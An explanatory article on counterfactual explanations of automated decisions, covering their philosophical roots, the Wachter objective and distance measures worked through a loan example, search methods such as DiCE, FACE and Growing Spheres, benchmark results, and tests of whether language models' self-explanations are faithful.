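# Counterfactual explanations of AI decisions and their use in testing text explanations

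## What a counterfactual explanation says

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision is a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. Suppose a woman who earns 50,000 a year applies for a loan and the bank's software refuses her. She asks why, and the bank answers, "With an income of 60,000 you would have been approved." The bank has picked one fact from her application and given a value at which she would have got the loan. It has not given her a formula or told her how the software works.

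The software here is a classifier, a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, in this example "approve" and "refuse". It works from a list of features that describe the case, such as income, age, the size of the loan and the number of open debts. Machine learning produces a classifier by fitting a mathematical function to many past cases, and that function can be far too complicated for anyone to read. The target model is the model whose decisions someone wants to explain. Each possible application is a point in a space with one dimension for each feature. The target model divides this space into a region of approvals and a region of refusals, separated by the decision boundary. The applicant's point is in the refusal region. If her income rises and everything else stays the same, her point crosses the boundary by the time her income reaches 60,000.

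Her application with 60,000 in place of 50,000 is a counterfactual input, a changed version of a real input that shows how the target model responds to the change. It becomes a counterfactual explanation when it changes the decision and someone offers it as the reason for the original decision. A counterfactual is valid if the target model decides differently on it, which anyone with access to the model can check by running it. It is minimal if it is valid and no smaller change, by some stated measure of distance, would have changed the decision. It is realistic if such an application could occur in the data, which rules out a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job.

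Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, combines the first two requirements in one definition. For a target model *f* and an original input *x*, a counterfactual is an input *c* that minimizes the distance *d*(*c*, *x*) subject to *f*(*c*) ≠ *f*(*x*). Several inputs may tie for the smallest distance. Without the requirement to minimize distance, a counterfactual can mislead the applicant. Freiesleben imagines two altered applications that are both approved and are identical except that one also changes the applicant's gender from female to male. Gender has no effect on this model's decision, but an applicant who saw only the version with the gender change would conclude that her gender had counted against her.

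### Where the idea comes from

Philosophers studied sentences of the form "if A had been so, C would have been so" long before AI classifiers existed. Because A is usually false, the actual facts do not obviously settle whether such a sentence is true. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, answered with possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have been, which he ranked by how closely they resemble the actual one. When A is possible, the sentence is true if some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but without C. Lewis took up a remark of David Hume's and built an account of causes on this analysis. In his account, one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without it. He deliberately left similarity vague, and thought that talk of causes inherits the vagueness.

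The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two features of such sentences that also apply to the bank's. First, adding to the supposition can make a true sentence false. A match would have lit if I had struck it, but perhaps not if I had struck it in a room without oxygen. Likewise, an income of 60,000 may win the loan, but not if the applicant also has a recent bankruptcy, so the bank's sentence is true only if all else stays the same. Second, the truth of such sentences depends on context. Whether Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults if he had commanded in Korea depends on which facts the speaker means to hold fixed. With a classifier, somebody has to make a similar choice about how to measure distance between inputs.

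Psychology supplied a second root. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from the social sciences and concluded that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. The event that happened is the fact, and the event the questioner had expected is the foil. If someone asks why a program labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", it is enough to reply that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six; eyes and wings need not come into it. A reply that ignores the foil can fail even when it is true. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut. It does not explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would account for either. (Not everyone accepts that all why-questions have a foil. Miller reports the view of Van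 Bouwel and Weber that people who are merely curious often ask about the plain fact.)

A foil is a different outcome, whereas a counterfactual input is a different set of circumstances, and papers often conflate the two. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that the distinction blurs when there are only two classes. This is true for the loan applicant, whose only alternative to refusal is approval. If the software could also refer her to a loan officer, the bank would need to know which of the two other outcomes she had in mind before choosing a useful counterfactual.

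The idea became prominent in machine learning through Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), written with European data protection law in view. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those variables had had other values and the rest had stayed constant. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. Lewis starts from a supposition and asks what would follow, whereas they start from an outcome and search numerically for the nearest supposition that would produce it. They argued that a modern model may contain millions of interacting internal variables, which no one knows how to convey to a layperson. It is easier to state how a decision depends on outside facts, and this can help a person understand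 the decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

Before Wachter and colleagues, David Martens and Foster Provost (2014) explained document classifications by finding words whose removal would change the result, such as those that led a classifier to label a website "adult". Wachter and colleagues cite that work but regard it as tied to documents. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020), Fernández-Loría, Provost (who also co-wrote the 2014 paper) and Han reject that reading and extend the framework to data of any type. They define an explanation as a set of inputs where changing all of them changes the decision but changing only some of them does not.

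The bank's explanation makes a causal claim only in a narrow sense, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out. Anyone with access to the software can test the claim by rerunning the software with a different income. The result shows how the software behaves, but not whether its criteria are sensible. If a model favored people born under Capricorn, a Wachter-style explanation would correctly cite the applicant's star sign.

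A single counterfactual also shows only some of what a decision depends on. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then asked what changes would bring each predicted grade to the average. The counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, while those for white students, from the same model, left race unchanged. So a counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that race affected the decision, but leaving race unchanged is not evidence that it was irrelevant.

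### Importance scores answer a different question

Many explanation tools score each feature's importance. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple, readable model to the target model's behaviour near one case. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which assigns each feature an importance value for a particular prediction using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it.

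Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20 per cent. The average applicant's risk is 15 per cent and our applicant's is 45. SHAP attributes 12 of the 30 extra points to her income, 10 to the size of the loan and 8 to past arrears. If these contributions add up, an average income would still leave her at 33 per cent, and an average income together with an average loan would leave her at 23. She would be refused both times. She could not learn this from the scores alone, because they divide up the predicted risk without taking the 20 per cent threshold into account. Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue against using importance scores to explain decisions mainly because a feature with a large score may not affect the decision, and a list of scores does not show whether changing one feature, two or all of them would be enough to reverse it. They add that this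 is not a criticism of using the methods for their own purpose, which is to explain predictions.

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) describe counterfactuals as showing which features are necessary for a result, while methods like LIME and SHAP lean towards showing which are sufficient. Their toy model has three yes-or-no features with weights 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and gives a positive result when the weights of the features present add up to at least 0.5. When all three are present, the first is necessary because removing it alone reverses the result, while removing only the second does not. The first is not sufficient, because by itself it contributes only 0.4.

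Researchers used counterfactuals to check the scores that methods such as LIME and SHAP give to features. To test whether a feature was necessary, they let only that feature vary and looked for inputs that changed the decision. To test whether it was sufficient, they held it fixed and varied everything else. On two standard datasets about income and credit, they found more counterfactuals by changing features outside the top three of LIME or SHAP than by changing any of the top three. On hospital admissions data with over 200 features, LIME ranked the patients' chief complaints first, SHAP ranked demographic features first, and the counterfactual method DiCE ranked triage features first. The two counterfactual methods in the study also disagreed with each other about the order of features, so DiCE's ranking may not be the correct one.

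The two families are also related. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions on the counterfactuals, Shapley-based scores are equivalent to scores that count how often counterfactuals change each feature. Such a count would still omit the figure of 60,000, which is the part the applicant can use.

### The same search can produce an attack

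An adversarial example is an input that resembles ordinary data but that a model gets wrong, usually because someone has altered it for that purpose. For example, an image classifier mistook a 3-D-printed turtle for a rifle. Attackers find such inputs by looking for a small change that crosses a decision boundary. The same kind of search produces counterfactual explanations, so Wachter and colleagues described the attacker's altered image as "a counterfactual by a different name". They attributed the difference between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations to distance measures that favour tiny changes to many pixels, and to results that lie slightly outside the space of real images.

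Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in what their features mean to people. A list of pixel values and a list containing income and age are mathematically the same kind of object, but only the second has features that people can use in an explanation. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared popular methods from both fields, identified conditions under which they are equivalent, and derived limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

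Freiesleben objects that an adversarial example has to be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual does not. If a classifier of handwritten digits never makes mistakes, the nearest image to a given 3 that it labels 9 really is a 9. That image is a counterfactual, but the classifier has no adversarial examples, so the two concepts cannot be identical. I think this argument settles the definition, but in practice images have so many dimensions that the nearest one across the decision boundary is likely to be unlike anything in the training data, where the model's label is unreliable. Tables with a few meaningful columns carry less of this risk, but they can still produce odd counterfactuals. In Freiesleben's loan example, the applicant gets her loan by declaring two more pets than she owns. "With two more pets you would have been approved" is then a true statement about the model, which could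 help a developer find a fault or an applicant cheat.

### Explanations in words

When a model's input is a table, one can name a feature and change it. A language model's input and output are text, and the easiest way to get an explanation from it is to ask. A text explanation gives a reason for a decision in ordinary language, and a self-explanation is a text explanation that a language model gives of its own answer. It can be a chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, or a post-hoc explanation, the reasons it gives afterward.

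In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich) in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. A reader of this explanation would expect the same answer about other pork dishes. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered no.

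The explanation was convincing because its facts were correct and its steps followed from one another. But the reply about pork belly is evidence that it was not faithful, meaning that it did not reflect what determined GPT-4's answer. This is not proof, because a model may apply its stated reason consistently but lack knowledge that the reader takes for granted. Chen and colleagues describe a model whose stated reason is "omnivores can use chopsticks" but which then denies that pigs can, because it does not classify pigs as omnivores. It is hard to believe that GPT-4 lacked the information that pork belly is pork. Even if it did, the explanation would still have given the reader a wrong idea of how the model answers.

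The word "plausible" can be confusing because papers often use it for convincing explanations, while others use it for realistic inputs. Miller makes a related distinction between an explanation and a justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how it was made. A self-explanation can easily be a justification in this sense.

Chen and colleagues tested whether convincing explanations tend to be faithful. They had people rate how convincing explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were, and compared the ratings with how often an explanation led to correct expectations about the model's answers to related questions. The correlation was 0.012 on one standard measure and 0.021 on another. The raters' scores correlated with each other at about 0.38, so careless rating does not explain the result. The figures cover only these two models, both now old, but they are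 enough to show that an explanation can be convincing without being faithful, and that training a model to give explanations people like may not make those explanations more accurate. Faithfulness alone is not enough for a reader either. A printout of all the model's internal weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict an answer.

Counterfactual inputs are thus used in two ways. In the loan case, the altered application is the explanation. In the Casablanca case, the explanation is a few sentences about pork, and the altered question tests it. An input that serves as an explanation has to change the decision, preferably through a small alteration, but a test question doesn't have to change the answer. The explanation only has to imply some answer to the test question, which can then be compared with the model's actual answer. For example, if a model says that eagles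 can fly because all birds can, the reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too, and the test is whether it does.

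## Computing a counterfactual for tabular data

If only income could vary, a bank could find the income that would have got an applicant her loan by entering higher and higher values until the software approved her. But an application has many features, and usually many combinations of changes would reverse the decision. A method for computing counterfactuals therefore needs a rule that ranks these changes and a procedure that finds the best one. Most methods for tabular data build on a rule that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, or replace part of it.

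### The Wachter objective

Write *x* for the original input, *x*′ for a candidate counterfactual input, *f* for the target model's numerical output and *y*′ for the output the applicant wants. The search looks for the *x*′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The squared term measures how far the output is from the wanted one, and it is zero when the candidate hits the target exactly. The distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) measures how much the candidate differs from the original. The positive number λ sets how much missing the target counts relative to changing the application. If λ is small, the expression is smallest when the application barely changes, which gives a close candidate that is not valid. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem for one value of λ, then raise λ and solve again until the output is close enough to *y*′.

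Training a model also uses an optimiser, but there it adjusts the model's internal weights and keeps the data fixed, whereas here it adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed. Freiesleben's definition strictly requires the decision to change, while this objective only penalises a failure to change it. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues explain in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* that the looser version is used because solving the strict one exactly may be practical only for certain types of classifier.

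For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all features, after dividing each change by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD is the median distance of a feature's values from their median. Suppose five customers earn 20, 34, 50, 66 and 90 thousand. Their median income is 50, their distances from it are 30, 16, 0, 16 and 40, and the median of those distances is 16. If the richest customer earned 900 thousand, the MAD would still be 16, while the more familiar standard deviation would rise sharply. Dividing by the MAD puts years and money on a common scale, and it makes a change of a given size count for less in a feature that varies a lot from customer to customer. If more than half the customers share the same value, as with a rare yes-or-no mark on a credit file, the MAD is zero, so the programmer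 can't divide by it and has to choose another scale.

### How the distance decides the explanation

Take a bank whose model is simple enough to work through by hand:

score = 0.05 · income − 0.10 · debt + 0.20 · years in job − 2

Income and debt are in thousands, and the bank approves anyone who scores 0 or more. An applicant earns 40, owes 12 and has spent one year in her job. Her score is 2 − 1.2 + 0.2 − 2 = −1, so the bank refuses her. She needs one more point, which she could get by earning 20 more, owing 10 less or staying in the job 5 more years, or by combining smaller changes to these features.

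In this example, the MADs are 16 for income, 4 for debt and 3 for years. The table gives the size of four possible changes under three distances. Each change brings her score to exactly 0.

| Change | Sum of raw units | Sum in MADs | Sum of squares in MADs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income +20 | 20 | **1.25** | 1.56 |
| Debt −10 | 10 | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| Years +5 | **5** | 1.67 | 2.78 |
| Income +11.0, debt −1.4, years +1.6 | 14.0 | 1.55 | **0.86** |

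With raw units, the bank would tell her to stay in her job for five more years. This answer depends on the units the bank happens to use. If it recorded time in the job in months, the five years would count as 60 units and the same rule would pick a change in debt instead. With changes measured in MADs, the answer is an income of 60. With squared changes in MADs, it combines changes to all three features. Every row is correct about this model, and the distance alone determines which one the applicant hears.

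The last two columns differ because their distances grow differently. One MAD of extra income adds 0.8 to her score, one MAD of extra years adds 0.6 and one MAD of repaid debt adds 0.4. When the distance adds up absolute changes (the L1 norm or Manhattan distance), the tenth MAD of change adds as much distance as the first, so the closest counterfactual changes only income. When the distance squares the changes, each further MAD adds more than the one before, so the closest counterfactual spreads the change across features. Wachter and colleagues prefer absolute changes because an explanation that names one feature is easier to take in than one that names eight.

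The same example shows the effect of λ. With absolute changes measured in MADs and a target score of 0, any λ up to 0.625 leaves the application unchanged. At λ = 1 the best income is 47.5, which gives a score of −0.625. At λ = 10 it is 58.75, and at λ = 100 it is 59.875. The best income approaches 60 but never reaches it, because the last bit of change would add more to the distance term than it would remove from the penalty for missing the target. A programmer who wants a valid counterfactual has to aim slightly past the decision boundary or round the result up, and then run the target model on it.

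The choice of distance matters just as much on real data. Wachter and colleagues tried three distances on their model of law students' grades. For one student with a previous grade average of 3.1 and an entrance exam score of 39, the model predicted slightly better than average results. Under squared raw distance, the counterfactual that lowered the prediction to average had a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. Dividing by the standard deviation changed these to 3.0 and 34.0. When they measured absolute changes in MADs, the grade average stayed at 3.1 and only the exam score fell, to 34.0. Raw distance also gave two other students impossible grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Grade averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an absurd change to them is small in raw units.

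Researchers use many other distances. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how features vary together, and the Gower distance, which handles numbers and categories in one formula. It notes that the choice of distance strongly affects results. Categories are hard to handle with any of them. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, whose method DiCE is discussed below, count 1 for a changed category and 0 for an unchanged one. They considered using how common each category is, but a common category can still be hard to move into, as when many people have a degree but getting one is difficult.

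Another approach measures each change by how many people the applicant would overtake. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, offer two such measures. The first is the largest percentile shift that any single feature has to make, so a value of 0.25 means at least one feature must move by 25 percentiles. In the second, the same shift counts for more near the top. Going from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income halves the share of people who earn more, while going from the 50th to the 55th reduces that share by only a tenth, and the measure depends on this ratio. Percentiles don't depend on units, but they still treat a shift in one feature as equally hard as the same shift in another, unless an expert specifies otherwise. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) argues that a purely algorithmic choice of measure may never capture what a change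 demands of a person. Somebody at a bank therefore has to choose the distance measure deliberately and be able to defend it.

### Further requirements

The Wachter objective asks for a counterfactual that is valid and close to minimal. Later work added requirements, and FairXCluster's *State-of-the-art on Counterfactual Explanations*, a survey from a Greek research project, shows how each one enters the formula. With all of them in place, the search minimises

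λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′) + *g*(*x*′ − *x*) + *l*(*x*′; *X*)

over candidates *x*′ from a permitted set *A*.

The set *A* keeps immutable features fixed and allows some others to change in one direction only. Age can only increase, so the bank can't advise an applicant to become ten years younger, and people can gain degrees but not lose them. The term *g* penalizes each changed feature, which favours explanations that mention few features. It differs from distance because a counterfactual can be close overall and still alter twenty features slightly. The term *l* penalizes departures from the training data *X* to keep the counterfactual realistic.

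People may also want more than one counterfactual. An applicant who can't raise her income may be able to repay debt. The bank rarely knows which of these she can do, so a method can return a set of counterfactuals and require them to differ from one another.

These requirements pull against each other. If real customers with an income of 60 nearly always have more than one year in their job, a realistic counterfactual has to change both features and so lies further away. *PAR* (2026), which compares methods on three standard datasets about income and credit, finds this tension across the methods it tests: more realistic counterfactuals are generally less close to the original. No formula settles how much distance a gain in realism is worth. The weights on the terms do that, and a person sets the weights. (None of the terms accounts for causal effects between features, such as a longer time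 in the job leading to a higher income.)

### Gradient descent

The gradient of a function shows how fast the function's value rises or falls as each input feature changes. Wachter and colleagues start from a random candidate, compute the gradient of the objective, and move the candidate a small step in the direction that lowers the objective. They repeat this until the objective stops falling, then raise λ and continue. The search can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so they run it from several random starts and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations. Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser capable of training the model worked about equally well.

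Gradient descent can change a feature by any amount, but many features can take only certain values. The law school data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned meaningless values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Limiting the values to between 0 and 1 would still have allowed 0.3. The solution was to run the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and to keep the closer counterfactual. A second experiment, on diabetes risk, added a limit that kept every feature within the range seen in the training data.

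This method suits neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly, if the person computing the explanation has access to the model's gradients. The output of a random forest (an average of many decision trees) changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 27 methods, describes gradient-based search as efficient and easy to scale but warns that it can settle on inputs unlike any real case.

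Gradient descent may slightly change features that the exact optimum under absolute distance leaves alone. In the worked example, the optimum changes only income, but an optimiser that takes small steps may leave debt at 11.97 and years at 1.02. *FlowCF* (Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, 2026) points out that a penalty on absolute changes only approximates a count of changed features, and that gradient descent can't minimise the count directly because the count jumps from one whole number to the next. A bank that uses this method should round negligible changes back to the original values and check that the decision still changes.

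### Integer programming

When the target model is a weighted sum, like the bank's score, it is possible to find the best counterfactual with certainty. Ustun and colleagues do this with an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For each feature that can change, they list the permitted changes and compute the cost of each in advance. Every item on the list gets a switch that is either 0 or 1. The solver then looks for the cheapest setting of the switches that meets two conditions: for each feature it picks exactly one change or none, and together the changes add enough to the score. For the loan applicant, the second condition reads

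0.05 · (change in income) − 0.10 · (change in debt) + 0.20 · (change in years) ≥ 1

Suppose her income can rise by at most 10 and she can wait at most one year. This rules out the changes of 20 in income and 5 in years. With the distance in MADs, the closest remaining solution is to raise her income by 10 and wait one year, which together gain 0.7 points, and to repay 3 of debt for the other 0.3. If she could not repay any debt either, she could gain at most 0.7 points, and the solver would prove that no solution exists.

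The main advantage of this approach is that it can prove that no solution exists. When gradient descent finds nothing, there may still be a solution. In the experiments of Ustun and colleagues, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find an optimal answer or prove that none existed. They audited credit models trained on data from 30,000 people and found that some of the models left people with no way to change a refusal. The cause was a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. They suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults.

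The solver can also list alternatives that use different combinations of features. After each solution, it runs again with an added condition that forbids the combination just used. For one person whom a model denied credit, the list included three options: paying $790 on the latest bill instead of nothing; paying $515 and having two recent months with a zero balance instead of one; or having four such months.

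The method works for linear models and models that can be rewritten as linear, such as sets of rules. These include many credit scorecards. For a neural network, one could fit a linear model to its behaviour near the applicant and solve that, but Ustun and colleagues caution that the proof would no longer hold. Other researchers have written exact programs for tree ensembles and some neural networks, but according to Ahmed and colleagues, the computing time often grows exponentially for large datasets or deep models.

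### Sampling outward from the applicant

Sometimes the person who needs the explanation can only send inputs to the model and read its decisions. For example, a doctor using a purchased diagnostic tool may have neither its gradients nor its training data. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues designed the Growing Spheres algorithm for this situation (*Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, 2017). The algorithm tries to minimize the straight-line distance from the original input plus a penalty for each changed feature. It first reduces the distance, then the number of changed features.

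The algorithm first draws random points inside a small sphere around the original input and classifies them with the model. If any point gets a different decision, the sphere is too large to locate the nearest boundary, so the algorithm halves the radius and draws again until every point gets the original decision. It then draws points in successive thin shells around the sphere, moving outward until a shell contains a point with a different decision, and keeps the closest such point to the original input. Finally, it tries to reduce the number of changed features by restoring the least-changed feature to its original value, then the next, for as long as the decision stays different.

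One of their tests used a random forest that predicted, from 58 features, whether an article on the news site Mashable would get more than 1,400 shares. For one article predicted to be "not popular", the final counterfactual changed only two features, both describing how widely people had shared related articles or keywords.

The last step can't always achieve this. If features are measured in MADs and the shells are thin, the algorithm would find a point for the loan applicant near the bottom row of the table above, with changes in all three features. The smallest change in MADs is the reduction of 1.4 in her debt. Undoing it would lower her score by 0.14 points and put her back below the boundary, so all three changes would stay, even though an income of 60 would have been enough by itself. The algorithm only undoes changes at the closest point and does not look for a different point that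 needs fewer.

Random sampling works with any model, including forests and software behind a web interface. It does not try to return a realistic case, which Laugel and colleagues accept because they want to explain the classifier rather than the world. It may also need a very large number of queries (their Mashable test drew 10,000 points at a time), which could rule it out if the model's owner charges for each query or limits their number.

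### Paths through real cases

In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) object to looking for the nearest point across the boundary. That point may lie where real cases are scarce and classifiers are less reliable, so an applicant who followed the counterfactual might get the loan and then default. Even if the point is realistic, there may be no sensible way to reach it. A low-skilled mortgage applicant told to double his salary may first have to acquire skills, which the counterfactual does not mention.

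FACE, short for Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations, only considers cases that exist in the data. It builds a network with one node for each known customer and connects customers who resemble each other. A connection is shorter the more alike the two customers are and the more other customers lie near the midpoint between them. The algorithm then deletes connections that nobody could follow, such as those between people of different sex or from an older person to a younger one. An applicant can ask for further deletions, for example if he is unwilling to get divorced. FACE then picks the customer whom the applicant can reach by the shortest path, considering only customers whom the model approves with enough confidence and who have enough similar customers around them. It finds this path with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method.

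The result is a real customer who got the loan and a chain of customers between that customer and the applicant. In a demonstration with images of handwritten digits, the chain ran from a 0 through other zeros to an 8. The loan applicant's chain might pass through people with gradually rising incomes who have been in their jobs for two years, then four. The chain shows that these intermediate situations occur, but it doesn't prove that one person could move through them, since each step compares different people.

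This approach gives more distant counterfactuals and depends on good data. If few approved customers resemble the applicant, the nearest one may differ from her in many ways that have nothing to do with the decision. The bank must also consider whether it may show one customer's record to another. The network can also be large, and *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) reports that a widely used implementation needs memory that grows with the square of the number of cases, so its experiments ran FACE on only a sample of the data. A related method called NICE needs less computation. It finds the most similar case with the other decision, then copies features from that case into the applicant's record one at a time, keeping those that help. FairXCluster lists NICE among the methods that work with any model.

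### Several different answers at once

Running a search from several random starts may yield several answers, but nothing stops them from being nearly the same. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which optimises a whole set of *k* counterfactuals *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ together. It minimises

(1/*k*) Σ yloss(*f*(*c*ᵢ), *y*) + (λ₁/*k*) Σ dist(*c*ᵢ, *x*) − λ₂ det(**K**)

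Here yloss is a penalty for not reaching the wanted decision *y*, dist is the average change per feature, measured in MADs or changed categories, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights, set to 0.5 and 1. **K** is a table of similarities between the answers. Its entry for answers *i* and *j* is 1/(1 + dist(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ)), which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. The determinant, det(**K**), is a single number calculated from this table.

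With two answers, the determinant is 1 minus the square of their similarity. The loan applicant's two options, 20 more income and 5 more years, differ by 1.25 MADs in income and 1.67 in years, an average of 0.97 over the three features. Their similarity is therefore 0.51 and the determinant is 0.74. If both answers raised only income, one by 20 and the other by 21, the similarity would be 0.98 and the determinant 0.04. Because the formula subtracts the determinant, the pair that changes different features gets the lower total, other things being equal. In a larger set, the determinant is zero if any two answers are identical.

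DiCE also changes the penalty for missing the target. A model that outputs a probability of repayment might approve anyone above 0.5. If the target is 1 and the penalty is the squared distance from the target, the search keeps changing the applicant's features well after the decision has changed, and the result is a larger change than she needs. Mothilal and colleagues use a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the output is a fixed margin past the boundary. After the optimisation, they restore the original values of numerical features that changed only slightly, one by one, for as long as the decision holds. Users can set a permitted range for each feature or name the features that may change.

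They tested DiCE on 500 people from each of four datasets. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when they asked for ten per person. On data about bail decisions, which has only one numerical feature, no rival method for neural networks could produce more than six for anyone. DiCE's counterfactuals were again farther from the person's original data, since distinct counterfactuals can't all be the nearest one.

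Unless a user sets limits, the counterfactuals can be useless as advice. In the income data, the model predicted that a single 22-year-old woman with a high school diploma earned less than $50,000 a year. One of her counterfactuals was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. This may interest someone checking the model for bias, but the woman can't act on it. This form of DiCE needs gradients, and it suits cases where a person can look through several options and the bank doesn't know which are practical for that person.

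### Generative models

A generative model learns what typical data look like and can produce new examples. One common type, the variational autoencoder, has an encoder that compresses each case into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and a decoder that turns the code back into a full case. Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, describe the usual search, which applies an objective like Wachter's but varies the latent code *z* instead of the features and gives the decoded case to the target model. The result should usually be realistic, because the decoder has learned to produce cases that resemble the training data, but it may not be if the optimisation reaches codes unlike any the decoder was trained on. The REVISE method runs gradient descent on the code, while CCHVAE needs no gradients and draws codes from a growing sphere,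 much as Growing Spheres does with features.

Generative methods tend to alter many features a little, because a small shift in the code affects everything the decoder produces. FlowCF, which Panagiotou and Ntoutsi published in October 2026, is designed to change fewer features. It pairs each refused case with its ten nearest approved cases and trains a network to predict the move from the refused case to the approved one. It then trains a second network that sets a gate for each feature, anywhere between closed and open. Each open gate adds to the training loss, and so does any failure to change the decision. In a last round of training, the first network learns to make shorter moves through the gates that remain open. After training, a closed gate leaves its feature at exactly the original value, and a user can permanently close the gates of immutable features.

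On six datasets, FlowCF changed 29 per cent of the numerical features, compared with 89 per cent for the best competing method, and its changes were 70 per cent smaller. Training and explaining 1,000 cases took under 35 seconds per dataset. This speed makes generative methods attractive to a lender that must explain thousands of refusals a day. But FlowCF learns from a copy of the target model and does not query the target model itself when it produces an explanation. The lender should therefore run each counterfactual through the target model before sending it.

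Images and time series depend on generative models more than tables do, because a single pixel or reading means little alone and the nearest input across the boundary tends to be an adversarial example. For images, many recent methods use diffusion models, which create a picture by removing noise from it in steps. DiME, an early example, uses the classifier's gradients to steer these steps towards the other class. According to *FiRe* (2026), estimating the clean picture from a noisy one saves computation, but errors in the estimate can make the classifier's gradients unstable. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) builds the classifier into the diffusion model and lets users switch recognisable concepts on and off. In time series, such as heart recordings, a change also has to fit with the readings before and after it. *What-if Explanations Over Time*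 (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) surveys methods that borrow from similar real series, edit characteristic patterns, follow gradients or use generative models. Success varies widely. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) reports an average flip rate of about 0.95 for its own method, while Glacier, a competing method, did well on some datasets and dropped to zero on others. In *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026), Glacier reached 0.36 on one dataset and another method, M-CELS, 0.23. The paper's own method nearly always produced valid counterfactuals, which were more realistic but lay further from the originals.

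### Benchmarks

Researchers who introduce a method usually decide how to compare it with others, so independent benchmarks are more useful for choosing one. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) provided an early standard benchmark with 11 methods. The most recent broad comparison is in *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), which ran 14 methods on 18 datasets with the same data splits and target models.

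No method was best overall. Most methods that explain one case at a time reached a flip rate of 100 per cent but differed on other measures. CADEX, which adapts a technique for making adversarial examples, found the closest counterfactuals, though often in regions with few real cases. DiCE changed the fewest features. CCHVAE and PPCEF, another generative method, combined near-perfect validity with realistic results. Running times ranged from under a second for the Wachter method to 474 seconds for CEGP, which steers the search towards typical members of the other class. CCHVAE took about 12 seconds. Methods that look for one rule for everybody sometimes did worse. AReS, for example, seeks a single fixed change for all refused cases and reversed only 17 per cent of decisions on a standard income dataset.

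*A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) reports a smaller comparison that includes four of the methods described above. These are its averages for a German credit dataset. Lower is better in every column except the last, which shows the share of cases in which the method found an answer.

| Method | Distance | Feasibility score | Features changed | Coverage |
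|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 1.69 | 3.92 | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| FACE | 5.05 | 1.91 | 8.12 | 1.00 |
| Growing Spheres | 7.65 | 5.79 | 10.73 | 1.00 |
| Wachter | 11.67 | 7.29 | 14.65 | 0.37 |

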